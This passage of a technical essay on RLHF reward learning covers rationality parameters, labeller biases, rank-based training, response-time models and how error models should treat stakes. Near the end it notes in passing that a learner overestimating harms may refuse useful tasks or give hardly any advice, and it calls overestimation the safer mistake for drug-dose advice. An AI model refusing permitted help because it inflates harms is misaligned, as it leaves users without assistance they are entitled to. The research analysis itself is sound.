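A lower β describes someone who is less consistent, but a biased person can be perfectly consistent and wrong. Consider the students in Nairobi who gave one of the two common answers to a reflection question, such as 5 or 10 shillings for the ball. Of these, 56% gave the wrong one. Suppose a share b of students believe the wrong answer is right, and let q be the chance that a student gives the answer they believe. Then

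P(right) = (1 − b) × q + b × (1 − q).

With b = 0.56 and q close to 1, the formula predicts that 44% of answers will be right even if every student wants the bonus. It also predicts that a larger bonus will help little unless it changes what students believe. A model with any positive β predicts that a bonus 100 times as large will greatly reduce errors, which didn't happen.

The learner can't infer b from the choices alone, since a student who knew the right answer and wanted to lose the bonus would make the same choices. It also needs questions with known answers, and some reason to think that people make similar mistakes on the questions of interest.

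Fitting β can compensate for some biases it wasn't designed to model. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it helped with short-sighted people, though usually less than a correct model of the bias did. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. The β that best described these optimists varied with the reward function, so a value fitted in calibration didn't carry over.

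Attention can produce a bias too. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of choosing an option are

β × gap + lean,

where the lean is a tendency towards one option that comes from what people expected before they looked. Lowering β reduces the effect of the gap but leaves the lean untouched. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models attention directly, using simulated drivers who attend to some kinds of obstacle more than others. It compares this with a standard learner that has a β, a fixed rate of random choices and some unknown extra rewards. If a driver hits a parked car because they didn't notice it, the standard learner can only put this down to noise or suppose that the driver didn't much mind.

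A labeller's biases may also change during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers shifts in a labeller's state that systematically distort their labels. If serious questions are more tiring or upsetting to read, such a bias could grow with the stakes, and a learner that lowered β would wrongly treat the bias as extra noise.

Modelling every bias separately is probably impossible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of known biases may omit important ones, and that a learner that discovers biases itself needs some constraint on what they can be. They favour resource-rational models, in which people make good use of limited time and mental effort. One such model, rational inattention, can produce both random errors and systematic bias. But these models don't easily explain why the students in Nairobi stopped thinking when another minute would apparently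 have earned them 65 cents.

### Margins and rankings

Other methods adjust each comparison instead of modelling the person who made it. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives each pair its own scaling factor, so the log-odds of a choice don't have to be proportional to the reward gap. But training produces this factor, so it adds no new information about how much was at stake.

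A developer can also subtract a margin from the gap before applying the logit formula, so the learner has to score the better answer further ahead. If people avoid a harm of 100 with log-odds of 10, a margin of 90 gives the right value. But the developer has to know the right value to choose the margin. Labellers' ratings, such as "slightly better" and "much better", could be used to set the margin roughly instead.

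*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of such ratings or other signs of preference strength. It sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. A dummy comparison with a gap of zero goes at the bottom, which pushes the model to score each chosen answer above the rejected one. The method sorts comparisons only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as one labeller's answers, because one person's quick decision may be slow for somebody else.

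They tested the method on real comparisons of text, with four labellers for each pair. Sorting pairs by how much the labellers agreed raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, and the method matched the performance of ordinary training using about 30% fewer pairs. Sorting by the labellers' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Sorting by response time didn't help, perhaps because the recorded time included filling in other ratings.

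Using only the order makes the method less sensitive to a wrong exponent. As long as people avoid a large harm more consistently than they choose a small benefit, the harm ranks first whether the exponent is 1 or 0.15. But the order doesn't show how much larger the harm is unless people also compare combinations, such as 20 small benefits against one harm. Agreement is also a poor sign of importance, since labellers may agree just as much about a glaring spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice.

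### What response times can and can't separate

Response times can in principle distinguish a strong preference from a cautious decision. In the drift-diffusion model, people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets the drift equal to the reward gap and the variance of the noise to 1, which gives

log-odds = 2 × threshold × gap

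average choice / average decision time = gap / threshold,

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. These are two equations with two unknowns, so an observer with enough data could solve for both. For example, a gap of 1 with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 10 with a threshold of 0.1 produce the same choices, but decisions take 100 times as long in the first case.

Decision times also remain informative when people almost never make mistakes. With a threshold of 1, raising the gap from 2 to 10 cuts the error rate from 1.8% to about one in 500 million, which is too low to measure, but the average decision time falls from 0.48 to an easily measured 0.10. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that for a simple class of reward functions, estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner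 uses only choices, and much more slowly when it also uses times. They confirmed the advantage with a large set of computer-generated images. But they simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the test doesn't show that real people's times would work as well.

In practice, both methods assume that the threshold is the same for every question, and recover only the gap divided by the threshold. This is a problem if people are more cautious when more is at stake. Suppose a recipe question and a drug question are equally hard, with a drift of 1, but the threshold is 1 for the recipe and 1.5 for the drug. The log-odds of a correct choice rise from 2 to 3, but the ratio of average choice to average time falls from 1 to about 0.67. A learner using the ratio would conclude that people care a third less about the drug question.

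Solving for the threshold as well wouldn't be enough. Higher pay for the same question can raise the threshold but doesn't change the drift, so a method that infers importance from the drift would miss the increase in stakes.

### Stakes as an input

None of the methods above takes the stakes of a person's choice as an input to the error model. The nearest approach in recent work is probably *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). It assumes that a person faces several environments with different rewards, and decides how much attention to give each by weighing the attention cost against the rewards available. The observer looks for rewards and an attention cost that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which hold if and only if the person's behaviour fits this theory. Errors depend on stakes because the person gives more attention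 when attention is worth more. However, inequalities usually allow a range of answers, so the method may not determine how large a harm is.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) uses stated dollar stakes to decide how much reasoning an AI model should do on each question. In one test, the researchers assigned stakes to math problems independently of their difficulty. Allocating effort by stakes did 28% worse than allocating it by difficulty when every mistake was equally expensive, but 11.5% better when the most expensive mistakes cost 100 times as much as the least expensive.

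A developer could tag human comparisons in the same way, giving each question a stakes rating S before anybody labels it. The error model would then be

β = β₀ × Sᵏ⁻¹.

This avoids the circularity because S doesn't come from the rewards the learner is estimating. But k would have to describe how labellers respond to stakes they only read about, and nobody seems to have measured that.

Another option is to change the labellers instead of the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people saw how each option scored on the measure that a particular choice model assumes they use. Their choices then fitted that model better, though the researchers caution that people may also have learned more about the task's true rewards, which could explain part of the improvement. Labellers could similarly see an estimate of the harm each answer might do, but they might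 simply copy it.

### Raising β, lowering it or leaving it fixed

People try harder when more is at stake, which is the best argument for raising β. In the experiments with coloured balls, better-paid participants looked for longer and made fewer errors. But a fixed β already predicts fewer errors at higher stakes, because the gap is part of the formula. Raising β as well would be right only if the exponent were above 1, and none of the group estimates from the experiments, credit card records or umpires' calls came close. β can still rise on a relative scale, such as the percentage saved on a purchase, but not on the common scale that a learner needs to add up rewards.

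The exponents support lowering β as stakes rise, since they were about 0.5 for credit cards and mostly between 0.10 and 0.16 for perception tasks and games. If k is right, making β proportional to the stakes raised to the power k − 1 completely removes the compression. This gives the same result as learning the values with a fixed β and then raising them to the power 1/k.

This correction magnifies any mistake in the data or in k. At an exponent of 0.15, the learner has to raise its values to the power 6.7. If it overestimates the log-odds of avoiding a harm of 100 by 10%, it values the harm at about 190, and if it underestimates them by 10%, at about 50. For stakes that labellers only read about, the exponent could be as low as 0.02, as in the invented example of a labeller who cares a little about strangers. The power would then be 50, and the labels would contain practically no usable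 information about how large the harm is. In that case, a developer would do better to use the labels only to decide which answer is better, and to get the size of the harm from another source, such as medical evidence.

Leaving β fixed and adding a floor doesn't require knowing the stakes or the exponent. It protects against the most damaging error, which is treating a few high-stakes mistakes as proof that people don't care about the outcome. The credit card customers are the best evidence for this approach. Its main weakness is that it doesn't recover the sizes of rewards, which a system needs to trade one outcome against another.

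The table shows how a learner with unlimited data would value a harm that is really 100 times as large as a small benefit. Every policy starts with the β that fits people's choices about the small benefit.

| Policy | True exponent 1 | True exponent 0.5 | True exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β rises, assuming an exponent of 1.25 | 40 | 6 | 1.7 |
| β fixed, no floor | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| β fixed, 5% floor | No upper limit | No upper limit | 2.2 |
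| β falls, assuming an exponent of 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 | 4 |
| β falls, assuming an exponent of 0.15 | About 20 trillion | 4.6 million | 100 |

Lowering β too much makes the learner overestimate harms, so it may refuse to do useful things, while lowering it too little makes the learner accept harms it should avoid. Overestimating harms is probably the safer mistake for a system that advises on drug doses, but a system that values a harm at 4.6 million instead of 100 would hardly give any advice.

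A developer can combine a falling β with a floor, since the floor limits the influence of individual mistakes and the falling β corrects the inferred sizes of harms. The developer still has to estimate the exponent from people like the labellers, doing similar work for similar pay. Without that estimate, the same labels would imply a harm of 4 if the developer assumed an exponent of 0.5, or a harm of 100 if the developer assumed 0.15.
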